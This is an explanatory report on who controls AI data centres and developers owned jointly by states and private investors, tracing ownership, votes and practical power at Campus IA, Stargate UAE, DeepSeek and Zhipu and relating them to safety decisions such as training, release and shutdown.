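# Who Controls AI Infrastructure Owned Jointly by States and Companies

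## What are jointly owned AI entities, and which decisions about them matter for safety?

Campus IA is a company created to design, finance and build very large AI data centres in France, starting in Fouju, a village outside Paris. RTE (2026), the operator of the French electricity grid, lists Campus IA's four shareholders: Bpifrance, the French public investment bank; MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates (UAE); Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models; and Nvidia, the American designer of the chips that most large AI models run on.

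A jointly owned AI entity is a company, fund or project in which both a state body and private investors hold ownership or contractual rights. Campus IA is one example, and such arrangements are common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, some of which were still only planned when the search ended in the third quarter of 2024. It found similar numbers of private, public and public-private projects, and nearly all the supercomputers were public or public-private.

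Shared ownership matters for AI safety because someone has to decide whether to train a powerful system, how to test it, whether to release it and when to switch it off. When a public bank, a foreign fund, a developer and a chip maker all hold shares, it can be hard to tell who makes these decisions, and even harder to tell who could hold the decision-makers accountable if a decision turned out badly.

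### The layers of AI infrastructure

An AI service depends on several things that can belong to different parties. It needs a site with buildings and a grid connection, and it needs chips. An operator runs the data centre day to day and often rents capacity to tenants, the companies that run their own models there. Training produces model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. People use the model through a deployed service, such as a chatbot or a government application.

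Other writers divide the stack differently. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) lists four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from five, with energy at the bottom. Both schemes include data centre operation in a broad infrastructure layer. An analysis of control should give the operator its own layer, because the company that runs a data centre often neither owns the building nor makes the model.

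A senior UAE official and two American companies control different layers of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI computers under construction in Abu Dhabi. According to the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The weights of any model that OpenAI runs there are a separate asset from the cluster.

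Who owns the chips varies more than who owns the buildings. Sometimes the developer buys them, as when Mistral borrowed $830 million to pay for 13,800 Nvidia processors for its own data centre (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*). India's government, through its IndiaAI programme, instead secured access to more than 18,000 processors from ten companies, which keep ownership and rent them to approved users at a discount for an initial three years.

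A data centre's operator may come from another country. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18% of the projects in their catalogue, but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the share by value was 56%. These figures are rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects and the catalogue stops before the largest recent ones. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a state controls the data centres on its territory.

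### The legal forms

States come into these layers by several legal routes:

- A state-owned enterprise is a company that a government controls through ownership, usually a majority of the shares. Beijing Energy, which belongs to the city of Beijing, launched a computing platform for researchers and start-ups.
- A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, for instance, owns a stake in G42.
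- A government guidance fund is a Chinese investment fund that starts with public money and tries to draw other capital into chosen industries. The best known is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which has bought into chip makers since 2014.
- A local government investment vehicle is a company through which a Chinese city or province borrows, invests and builds. The city of Hefei used one in 2020 to put money into the electric-car maker NIO.
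- A public investment bank lends to companies and buys shares in them on the state's behalf, as Bpifrance does.
- A special-purpose joint venture is a company that several partners create and own together for a single project. Campus IA is one.
- A public-private partnership is a long contract under which a company builds or runs something that the state funds, commissions or partly owns. IndiaAI's arrangement with its chip suppliers is a fairly short-lived relative.
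- A minority stake is a shareholding too small to outvote the other owners, such as the US government's holding in the chip maker Intel.

One project can combine several of these forms. A public bank can own part of a joint venture, which can rent its data halls to a company in which a sovereign fund holds shares. A state can also acquire a stake without paying cash. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness suggested that public computing centres give AI developers free capacity in return for equity options, royalties or dividends.

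The name of an ownership arrangement is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that governments should hold AI shares passively, through a separate fund whose votes are capped or suspended. A state that owned 5% of a company on those terms would have no say in how the company trains its models. Yet a 1% holding can give a state substantial influence if it carries a board seat or a veto, as China's special management shares do. Tracing control therefore requires looking beyond percentages to votes, contracts and appointments.

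### Seven decisions, and who can take them

A safety decision is a choice to train, test, release, restrict, monitor or shut down an AI system, or to report an incident. The table sorts these decisions by which party can make them in practice, though law or contract may limit that ability.

| Decision | Who can take it | Who else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The developer | The chip owner and the operator, by refusing capacity |
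| Testing before release | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model | Customers, investors and regulators, by making tests a condition |
| Releasing the weights | Whoever holds the weights | Almost nobody once copies are public |
| Choosing customers | The service provider for the model; the operator for computing capacity | The chip supplier, through its terms of sale |
| Monitoring use | The service provider, who can see requests and answers; the operator, who can see which tenant uses how many machines | The tenant, by limiting what the operator may inspect |
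| Reporting an incident | The company that notices it | Regulators, where they can demand a report |
| Shutting down | The service provider for the service; the operator for the machines | The site owner or power supplier, by cutting off the whole site |

Much of the difficulty comes from two decisions on the list, releasing weights and shutting a model down. Releasing weights is the only one that cannot be reversed. After publication, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, so everyone who has downloaded it can choose who uses their copy, how to monitor it and when to shut it down. Shareholders in a data centre can do little about that afterwards. A shutdown is also less effective than it looks. An operator can stop the machines in its own data centres, but if the developer keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere, the model can be running again within days.

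The operator still has a strong position. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and others, describe how operators could help governments by keeping records of who uses large amounts of computing, checking whether AI companies honour commitments about that use, and enforcing rules by withholding capacity. An operator could notice that a tenant had begun an unusually large training run, but could not tell from the machine logs whether the resulting model was dangerous. Judging that requires access to the model itself.

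The table's middle column lists no shareholders. Owning part of a data-centre company does not entitle a public bank to decide what a tenant trains there. The bank would have to persuade the board to write a condition into the tenant's contract, perhaps a duty to test models before release or a right for the operator to suspend service after an incident, and the operator would then have to use that right. State bodies often invest in land, power and chips, while the developer makes most of the decisions in the table.

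### Accountability, ownership and control

People and organisations are accountable for a decision when they must explain it to someone who can impose consequences, such as a fine, damages, dismissal or the loss of a licence. Accountability requires both the duty to explain and the power to impose consequences. In September 2026 Reuters asked about plans to spread the UAE's AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase, over several sites after Iranian attacks. G42 replied that the details were under continuous review and did not elaborate, as The Straits Times reported, and the UAE's technology ministry did not respond. Neither had to answer Reuters, and Reuters could not penalise them. A published safety policy likewise doesn't create accountability if no one can punish a breach of it.

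Ownership is a legal claim on assets and profits, often with voting rights, while control is the ability to make a decision happen. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) offers a usable technical definition of control as the capacity to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate them and act. An operator might have this capacity without having to explain its decisions to anyone.

Ownership, control and accountability do not always go together in practice. A holder of non-voting shares has ownership without control. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle will have considerable control over machines in a cluster that G42 builds. Control without much accountability is a real possibility in the UAE, where, as Sitaraman and Parek observe, members of the ruling families both invest privately in AI projects and head government agencies that can shape the rules for those projects. An investor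 is only weakly accountable to a regulator who is the same person or a brother.

A data centre's operator can also be accountable to more than one government. The country where the data centre stands can claim jurisdiction over it, and so can the operator's home country. For example, an American operator in Abu Dhabi may have to answer to the US government for its conduct in a building that an Emirati company owns. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues add that whether a legal claim gives a government control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

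Governments that pursue "sovereign AI" usually want control more than ownership itself. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) includes autonomy over safety controls in its definition of the term, and places countries on a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. This is a sensible way to describe a country's position, but it doesn't address whether the people who gain autonomy will have to justify how they use it.

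### The Vanderbilt classification

The most developed attempt to classify state involvement in AI is *The Global Rise of Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Parek, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator at Vanderbilt University. It compares government programmes in Asia, Europe, North America and the Gulf and finds four approaches.

Under outsourced provision, a government contracts with private companies for computing or models. Examples are IndiaAI and the American pilot programme that gives researchers access to resources donated by companies such as Amazon and OpenAI. In networked collaboration, the state pays and universities or non-profit institutes do the work, as in Canada's AI institutes. In state-corporate fusion, governments act inside the market through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. China and the UAE are the leading cases. The last approach is the public option, in which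 a public body builds and runs the system itself. An example is Japan's ABCI supercomputer, which sells time to both companies and researchers.

The scheme helps show who makes safety decisions, though Sitaraman and Parek did not design it for that purpose. With a public option, the state's own staff can choose the users. For example, applicants to ABCI must describe their project and say how much computing they need before they get any. With outsourced provision, the company keeps nearly every decision in the table, and the government can influence those decisions only through its contract. Sitaraman and Parek also recognise that one country can use different approaches at different layers. The UAE relies on state-linked companies for data centres, but a government research institute developed its Falcon language models.

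The authors hardly discuss safety. Their definition of "public AI" deliberately excludes regulation and other governance, and the five tradeoffs they weigh are state capacity, dependence on private companies, market competition, geopolitics and the distribution of economic gains. They do warn that dependence on a few companies can prevent legal accountability and impede oversight, and they expect governments that build their own systems to become better regulators. Both points are plausible and relevant here, but knowing which of the four approaches a country follows does not tell us who may halt a training run or who must be told when something goes wrong.

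*Public AI*, an article on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), replaces the four boxes with a gradient of six levels and scores a system on its public attributes, public functions and public control. Treating control as a separate property is an improvement, but the article's notion of public control is loose. It implies "public oversight, funding, and/or production", so a state that only pays might seem to qualify.

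Joint ownership poses another problem for the Vanderbilt scheme. Sitaraman and Parek thought state-corporate fusion was probably unfeasible in countries that do not already control major corporations, or whose political leaders do not act as investors. Their paper appeared in May 2025, the same month Campus IA's partners announced their venture, and the US government has since taken a stake in Intel. France and the United States have become part-owners, with some of the shares or a seat among several partners, but they have not taken the kind of control over companies seen in China and the UAE. The fusion category does not distinguish part-ownership from full control.

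## How can an outsider work out who controls one?

To tell part-ownership from full control, an outsider has to trace a company's money, votes, contracts and machines through public records, and note what the records leave out. DeepSeek, an AI model developer in Hangzhou, China, is a good test case. It first raised outside money in June 2026, then raised about twice as much in a second round that autumn. Both rounds left entries in China's company register.

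### Five steps

1. Work out each investor's look-through share, its economic share of the company, by multiplying the percentages along the chain of ownership. Company registers and the stock-exchange filings of listed investors supply the percentages. The trail usually ends at a private fund, which rarely has to name its backers.
2. Find out who votes the shares and who appoints the board. Registers often name directors and the managers of partnerships, and a company's articles of association set its voting rules. Here the trail tends to end at a partnership agreement that nobody has to publish.
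3. Look for vetoes and contracts. Shareholder agreements can contain vetoes, and a lender or supplier can constrain a company without owning any of it. Such documents mostly stay private unless the company lists its shares or somebody sues.
4. Identify who operates the machines and who holds the model weights. Terms of service, building permits and data-centre announcements help with the machines. Company registers do not record who has copies of the weights.
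5. Look for informal power: who made the key appointments, who grants the licences, and who has party or family ties to whom. Official biographies and appointment notices can reveal a connection, but they seldom show whether anyone used it.

The steps run from the best documented to the worst, and unfortunately the later ones also tend to be more relevant. At step four, an outsider is more likely than at step one to find the person who could stop a training run tonight.

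How much an outsider can learn from the early steps depends on the country. China's company register is unusually informative. It lists the shareholders of private companies and the members of partnerships, with their percentage stakes, and commercial websites republish the entries. Delaware, where many American AI companies are registered, does not publish lists of shareholders. In 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of companies' ultimate owners to the general public.

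### Tracing DeepSeek's money

Most investors in DeepSeek's second round joined a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which bought the shares. According to the register entries in 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company, and the investment arm of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, holds 7.6522% of Chengyan. Multiplying the two percentages gives China Mobile's indirect share of DeepSeek, about 1.32%. If an investor holds shares through several routes, its total share is the sum of its shares through each route.

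Registered percentages appear to be a good guide to economic shares. After the first round, the luggage maker Anhui Korrun told its stock exchange that a fund it had backed, managed by the investment firm Monolith, indirectly held 0.8265% of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters story, calls the filing rare public evidence, since DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose anything. Percentages from the register lead to almost the same figure. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts Monolith's share of the first-round partnership at 9.7% and the partnership's share of DeepSeek at about 8.52%, and multiplying the two gives 0.826%.

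The sums of money in the register are much less useful, because they can be far below the price paid. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* shows that the internet company Tencent has a registered contribution to Chengyan of only RMB 329 million. Tencent reportedly paid RMB 10 billion, about 30 times as much.

Another easy mistake is to confuse a share of a funding round with a share of the company. State investors supplied about 27% of the second round's RMB 105.5 billion (about $16 billion), against 2% of the first round. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed them in Chinese. But the new shares made up only about 17.4% of DeepSeek once the round was complete, so 27% of the money bought less than 5% of the company. The register allows a more detailed estimate:

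| State-linked investor | Route into DeepSeek | Look-through share |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile's investment arm | 7.6522% of Chengyan | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities' investment arm | 7.6522% of Chengyan | 1.32% |
| A fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.7826% of Chengyan | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.8696% of Chengyan | 0.50% |
| Two investors linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.9131% of Chengyan | 0.33% |
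| A fund linked to the chip maker SMIC | 1.5974% of Chengyan | 0.28% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Direct shares | 0.39% |
| Total | | About 5% |

The total depends on a broad definition of the state. The table counts the full stakes of CITIC Securities, CICC and SMIC, although all three also have private shareholders, and the full stake of each fund linked to a state company. The Information probably used a similar definition, because the investors in the table account for about 27% of the round's money. If only China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the National AI Industry Investment Fund count as the state, the state's share of DeepSeek falls to about 3%.

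Correcting other errors could raise the figure. The table leaves out any state money inside the private venture funds that took part in either round, and outsiders can't fully trace that money. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, traced Monolith's second-round fund back to 13 listed companies, including the drinks chain Mixue and the mining group Zijin, each with its own shareholders. DeepSeek probably knows more than the public does, since it vetted the funds' backers and turned at least one away.

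### Tracing the votes

Multiplying the stakes along a chain of ownership gives a party's look-through share, which measures its financial interest but not its control. A party that owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a developer has a look-through share of only 26%, yet it can outvote everyone else at both levels.

A limited partnership separates money from control even more sharply. The limited partners put in the money, but Chinese law bars them from managing the partnership. The general partner manages it and normally casts its votes. Chengyan's general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, holds 0.0001% of the partnership. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 99% of Chengce and that Chengce also manages the first-round partnership. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives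 DeepSeek's value after the round as RMB 615.5 billion ($91.7 billion). At that value, Chengce's own interest through Chengyan is worth roughly RMB 100,000, but Chengce controls a block of shares worth more than RMB 100 billion.

Liang barely needs the extra votes he gets from the two fundraising partnerships. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his direct and indirect holding at about 67.42%, just over the two-thirds that Chinese company law requires for the biggest decisions, such as changing the articles of association or dissolving the company. That figure appears to be an economic share. If so, the partnerships give him roughly another 24% of the votes, for a total of about 92%. Most of the remainder probably belongs to other members of Ningbo Cheng'en, an older partnership that also owns DeepSeek shares directly, and its manager would cast those votes.

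### Did one state fund get special treatment?

Several news outlets have repeated a June 2026 report by The Information that the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, was the only outside investor in the first round to get a vote. The Information attributed this to people with knowledge of the deal. The Reuters story about Korrun's filing is not the source of the claim, as it does not mention the fund.

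*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's story, sets out the terms. The other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed. They got financial information and priority in later rounds, but no votes at DeepSeek, and they could not sell for five years. The fund invested RMB 1 billion directly in DeepSeek, with votes and no lock-up. In October, The Information further reported that the lock-up would end early if DeepSeek listed its shares.

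The register supports the central part of this. In July it listed the fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28% of DeepSeek, 东方财富网 reported. Direct shareholders in a Chinese limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless the articles set a different rule, so the fund probably has a vote. The lock-up is harder to confirm because its terms would be in a private agreement.

Press accounts of the second round are less clear about the fund. 智东西 relays that it invested another RMB 1 billion, without giving the route. The register suggests that this money was direct as well:

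- The fund is not among the 31 new partners in Chengyan.
- DeepSeek's registered capital rose by RMB 3,471,211, and Chengyan took RMB 3,438,974 of that. Somebody else took the other RMB 32,237, which would have cost about RMB 0.98 billion at the price of the round.
- If Tencent's RMB 10 billion bought its 9.5653% of Chengyan, the partnership raised about RMB 104.5 billion in all. That is about RMB 1 billion less than the reported total for the round.

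The fund is by far the most likely buyer of the missing stake, but this is an inference, because an existing shareholder could have bought it instead. The fund's new shares would normally carry votes like the old ones. Together, the two purchases would give the fund about 0.39% of DeepSeek.

State ownership alone was not enough to get an investor these terms. According to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), China Mobile and China Telecom joined the partnership, whose members have no vote at DeepSeek. 杨 heard of another state investor that stayed out of the round; its own rules barred it from joining such a structure.

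### Contracts, machines and weights

Any vetoes at DeepSeek would be in a shareholder agreement, which the company has not published. Generous vetoes are unlikely, because investors who asked for better terms were told there was nothing to negotiate, as 杨 reports, and they received little material about the company. The state fund or Tencent could still have a special right. More may come out soon, since 刘 relays reports that DeepSeek plans to submit a prospectus for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026. A prospectus normally has to identify the controlling shareholder and describe unusual voting rights.

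The share register is a poor guide to who runs DeepSeek's machines, and it may not even show where most of the staff work. The operating company had only 46 employees with social insurance in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). That is very few for a leading AI developer, and some of the people who train and run the models may work for related companies. An outsider would need other sources to find out which company employs the engineers, which one owns or rents the chips, and whose administrators can copy an unreleased model.

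DeepSeek has already published the weights of its best-known models, including R1. Liang will probably decide whether to publish the next model's weights. He is the chief executive and has voting control, and people close to him told The Information that he strongly favours open release. This inference rests on his position and reputation, as no public document gives him the final say over a release.

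An investor without votes could also gain practical power by doing business with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek ran a model in China Mobile's data centres, China Mobile could switch off the machines, which matters far more in an emergency than a 1.32% economic share. Some investors expect to do business with DeepSeek, so their contracts deserve at least as much attention as their shareholdings.

Parties without an ownership stake can also have practical power. During the four months of the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about RMB 15 million to RMB 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. This was one reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the round, according to 智东西's summary of The Information's reporting. American export restrictions help keep such chips scarce in China, so officials in Washington have some influence over when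 DeepSeek can start a large training run.

Three different parties can therefore supply the money, hold the votes and have practical power. Tencent, China Mobile and the other partners supplied the money in the second round, but Liang's management company got the votes that came with it. Whoever runs the servers and holds the weights has practical power over a model, within limits that chip suppliers and governments set.

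### Informal power, and whether the state's vote matters

Appointments are the most visible kind of informal power, but at DeepSeek they reveal little. DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* names Pei Tian as the company's legal representative, the person who can sign on its behalf under Chinese law. Someone reading the register could easily mistake Pei for the person in charge. The new finance chief came from a private investment firm, which gives no sign that the state chose him. Party ties and official pressure are harder to see from outside than appointments.

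One might object that the state fund's vote matters little. A 0.39% holding cannot pass or block a resolution by itself, while Chinese regulators can keep a model off the domestic market even if the state owns no shares.

For DeepSeek this objection is mostly right. If the fund sold its shares, the state would lose a voice at shareholder meetings but keep all its power to license, inspect or punish. State-linked investors put nearly RMB 28 billion into a partnership that gave them no votes. This is weak evidence that the state doesn't depend on votes to influence the company, since the investors may have only wanted the returns. The first funding round also supports the objection. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that observers had expected the state's Big Fund to lead the round, but Liang became the largest backer with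 about RMB 20 billion of his own money.

The direct stake does give the state access to internal documents that regulation may not. Chinese company law entitles a direct shareholder to read the minutes of shareholder meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, so an official might learn of a plan months before the company applies for permission to offer the resulting model. Pressure from a shareholder is also harder to trace than a regulator's order, since a phone call to the founder leaves no public record.

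The objection is much weaker when the state that owns the shares does not regulate the company. The UAE cannot license or fine a data centre in Fouju. Its influence over Campus IA has to come from MGX's money, votes and contracts, so the size and terms of the shareholding matter a great deal.

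## What can state shareholders decide in Chinese AI companies?

The Chinese state both owns shares in AI developers and regulates them, but through different bodies. City and district governments hold many of the state's shares, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, a central agency, decides which AI services may be offered to the public.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, provides the clearest information about shareholders. To list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it had to publish a prospectus that disclosed its main investors, their stakes and the special rights they had held.

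### How government guidance funds work

Chinese cities usually buy into technology companies through government guidance funds, most of which are limited partnerships. A government joins as a limited partner and contributes money from taxes, land sales, state-owned enterprises or state banks. Other investors may also join. The general partner manages the fund and votes the shares the fund holds in companies. It can be a state-owned company or a private venture capital firm.

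Zhipu's investors include both types and some mixtures. The city of Beijing supplied 99% of the money in its AI industry fund, which has two general partners, one belonging to the city and the other to the private firm Qiming Venture Partners. A district of Tianjin supplied two-thirds of the money in another fund but left the management to a private investor with a 0.2% stake. The government of Hunan province controls the manager of a third fund, though that manager has only 4.25% of the money in it and 49 other partners have the rest.

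Cities want more than a financial return, so their fund agreements have commonly required managers to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local businesses. A company from elsewhere can help meet this quota by opening a subsidiary that hires people and pays tax in the city. Zhipu has subsidiaries in Shanghai, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Tianjin, whose governments all helped to fund it. The Tianjin subsidiary, set up in October 2024, has registered capital of RMB 950 million, the same amount that the Tianjin fund invested in Zhipu two months later. The prospectus does not connect the two figures, but the district probably made its investment conditional on a local operation of the same size.

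In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to stop creating funds as a way of luring companies, and encouraged them to lower or drop the local quotas. Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai completed their investments in Zhipu after that.

Under finance ministry rules from 2015, a fund's investors share its losses, and the government can lose no more than it put in. The government may give up some of its profit to attract private partners, but it may not guarantee them against a loss. Investors can also shift risk to the company with a redemption right, which lets them sell their shares back to it if things go badly. Zhipu's investors had this right until June 2025. They gave it up just before the company applied to list, on condition that the right would return if the application failed or took more than a year.

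### What the national data show

Government funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries over about a decade, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). About 23% of that, or $210 billion, went to AI-related firms. The AI share is uncertain because the brief counts 1.4 million such firms in one place and just over 9,000 in another.

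The brief summarises *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, a 2024 working paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined three databases of Chinese companies and investments from 2000 to 2023. Because government funds often invest in other funds, they traced the money from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate ones and linked more than 90% of it to particular firms. They then compared these investments with about 331,000 private ones.

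Of the 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private investors, 71% got the government money first. The government funds tended to choose firms that had produced less software. By 2023, those firms' output had grown by 500%, faster than that of privately backed firms, which still produced more in total.

The economists think a government investment signals to private investors that a firm suits local policy. Supporting this, private investors were more likely to follow when the fund came from the firm's home town, where officials would know the firm best. But government funds may simply invest at an earlier stage, so they would often come first even if they influenced nobody. The growth figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a firm with little software can easily multiply its output.

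These data show who invested, but not who voted or what a city asked for. If the signalling explanation is right, a city has considerable power over a young company, because its refusal to invest could deter other investors. The city could therefore affect whether a developer survives long enough to train a large model, but that doesn't mean it can decide how the developer tests the model.

The state's bargaining power has probably grown since the period these data cover. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A developer that wants to avoid state money now has few other sources of capital inside China, unless it can sell shares to the public.

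### Who owns Zhipu

Most of Zhipu's early money came from private investors, such as the venture firm Legend Capital and the delivery company Meituan. But in its last financing before the listing, which ran from late 2024 to May 2025, funds with mostly local government money supplied RMB 3.4 billion of the RMB 4.38 billion raised, or 78%.

The table gives the main state-backed stakes immediately after the Hong Kong listing.

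| Main source of the money | Fund | Who controls the manager | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidian district, Beijing | Zhongguancun Science City | The district | 1.88% |
| City of Beijing | AI industry fund | The city and Qiming | 1.81% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | Daxing Industrial Fund | The district | 1.13% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | Zhihui Linghang | A private investor | 1.88% |
| City of Hangzhou | Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | The city | 1.31% |
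| City of Zhuhai | Zhuhai Huafa | The city | 1.88% |
| Chengdu's high-tech zone | High-tech Orinno | The zone | 1.13% |
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | Haihe Fuxin Youda | A private investor | 3.57% |
| National pension reserve | Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | Legend Capital | 1.52% |

Together these nine funds had about 16% of Zhipu, but private managers vote 7 of those 16 percentage points. The founders and their employee shareholding vehicles had about 30% and have agreed to vote together, so they outweighed the funds combined. Saudi Arabia also had a stake of 1.13% through Prosperity7, which belongs to the venture arm of its state oil company, Aramco.

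Press announcements are a poor substitute for the prospectus. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that two Shanghai state investors had announced an investment of RMB 1 billion in Zhipu. The prospectus shows only RMB 500 million from their fund. The other half may have been due later or gone to a local subsidiary.

The stakes have probably shrunk slightly since the listing. In July 2026 Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares (The Standard, *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*, 2026). An issue of that size would shrink each stake in the table by about 4%, for example from 1.88% to 1.80%.

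### What the shares allow the cities to decide

None of the cities appears to have a representative on Zhipu's board. A December 2025 filing by Zhipu, then registered in English as Knowledge Atlas Technology, lists nine directors. Two are co-founders who run the company, one is a co-founder who teaches at Tsinghua University, and one represents the employees. Two come from the private investors Legend Capital and Ant Group, and the other three are independent.

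Public money indirectly strengthened a private firm's claim to one of these seats. Legend Capital used its right as an investor to nominate its president to the board, and about a quarter of the shares it managed belonged to the fund holding national pension money.

Before the listing, investors had a more useful power, which was to approve the annual budget for spending the money Zhipu raised. Computing is the main expense in such a budget. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu paid its five largest suppliers, all of which sold computing services, about RMB 780 million, roughly four times its revenue. An investor with a say over the budget could in principle have refused to fund a large training run or insisted on more money for testing. The prospectus does not show whether each investor had a veto or whether anyone ever objected. The investors also had rights to information and to nominate directors,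 but all their special rights ended when the shares began trading.

Since then the cities have had ordinary votes, unlike most state investors in DeepSeek, who got non-voting partnership interests. But these votes cover few safety decisions. Shareholders elect directors, change the articles of association and approve new shares, but they do not vote on whether to publish the weights of the next model. In June 2026 Knowledge Atlas Technology told shareholders that its plan to issue shares in Shanghai would need a special resolution, which in China takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The nine funds could not block such a resolution if every shareholder voted. They might block it at a poorly attended meeting if the eight local governments and the pension fund all opposed it.

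The cities cannot easily threaten to sell their shares, because Chinese law bars all pre-listing shareholders from selling until January 2027. The cities also have little financial reason to slow the company down. Haidian's fund paid RMB 500 million for shares worth about HK$13 billion at the bottom of the July price range, a gain of more than twentyfold. Officials who supervise the fund can punish its managers for losing public money, but it is much less clear that they would punish managers for ignoring a safety problem.

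Zhipu also needs the cities less than it did. It sought about $4 billion in its July share sale, more than three times what it had raised in total before it went public. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported plans to raise a further RMB 15 billion in Shanghai. But the Shanghai listing gives the central government a say, because the securities regulator and the stock exchange must both approve it. They could delay billions in funding for training without owning any shares.

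### Influence without a large stake

Special management shares are small state holdings that come with a board seat or a veto. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) traces them to a 2013 Communist Party proposal for state-owned media. The state has since extended them to private internet companies. For example, an investment fund under the Cyberspace Administration has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

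These shares can carry vetoes over investment plans and executive appointments. A veto over investment could stop a training run, and a veto over appointments would affect who decides on releases. However, the state has typically bought into subsidiaries that run media and social platforms, which gives it strong influence over a deployed service, including whom it serves and how it monitors users. If another company in the group owns the model weights, the state's director may never vote on releasing them. Zhipu's investors gave up all their special rights when it listed, which leaves no obvious room for such a share in the listed company.

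The influence of Party committees is harder to assess. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the Party's rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does, so a state telecoms operator's committee could discuss whether to cut off a tenant's machines. A private developer's committee has no comparable formal power. If the founder or head of research is a member, its discussions could still affect any safety decision, from training to shutdown, but outsiders would rarely find out.

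Personal ties can have the same effect. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controllers had no formal connection to the party-state. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held positions in national political bodies. Such positions are so common among successful Chinese executives that they are weak evidence of who made a particular decision.

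State customers have more concrete influence. A Beijing government agency accounted for 11% of Zhipu's revenue in 2022, and a public university in Shenzhen for 10% in 2024. A customer of that size can ask for extra tests before it buys. The university also had the model installed on its own premises. This arrangement lets a customer monitor how people use its copy and switch it off, while the developer may see very little. It gives the customer no control over other copies.

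Registration with the Cyberspace Administration reaches further than any of these. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Providers submit their assessment, test questions and lists of blocked keywords to the provincial office, which runs its own checks before sending the file to the national office. Zhipu's chatbot was among the first to pass.

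A technical standard from 2024 sets the pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Most of the risks on the standard's list concern content, such as political material, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

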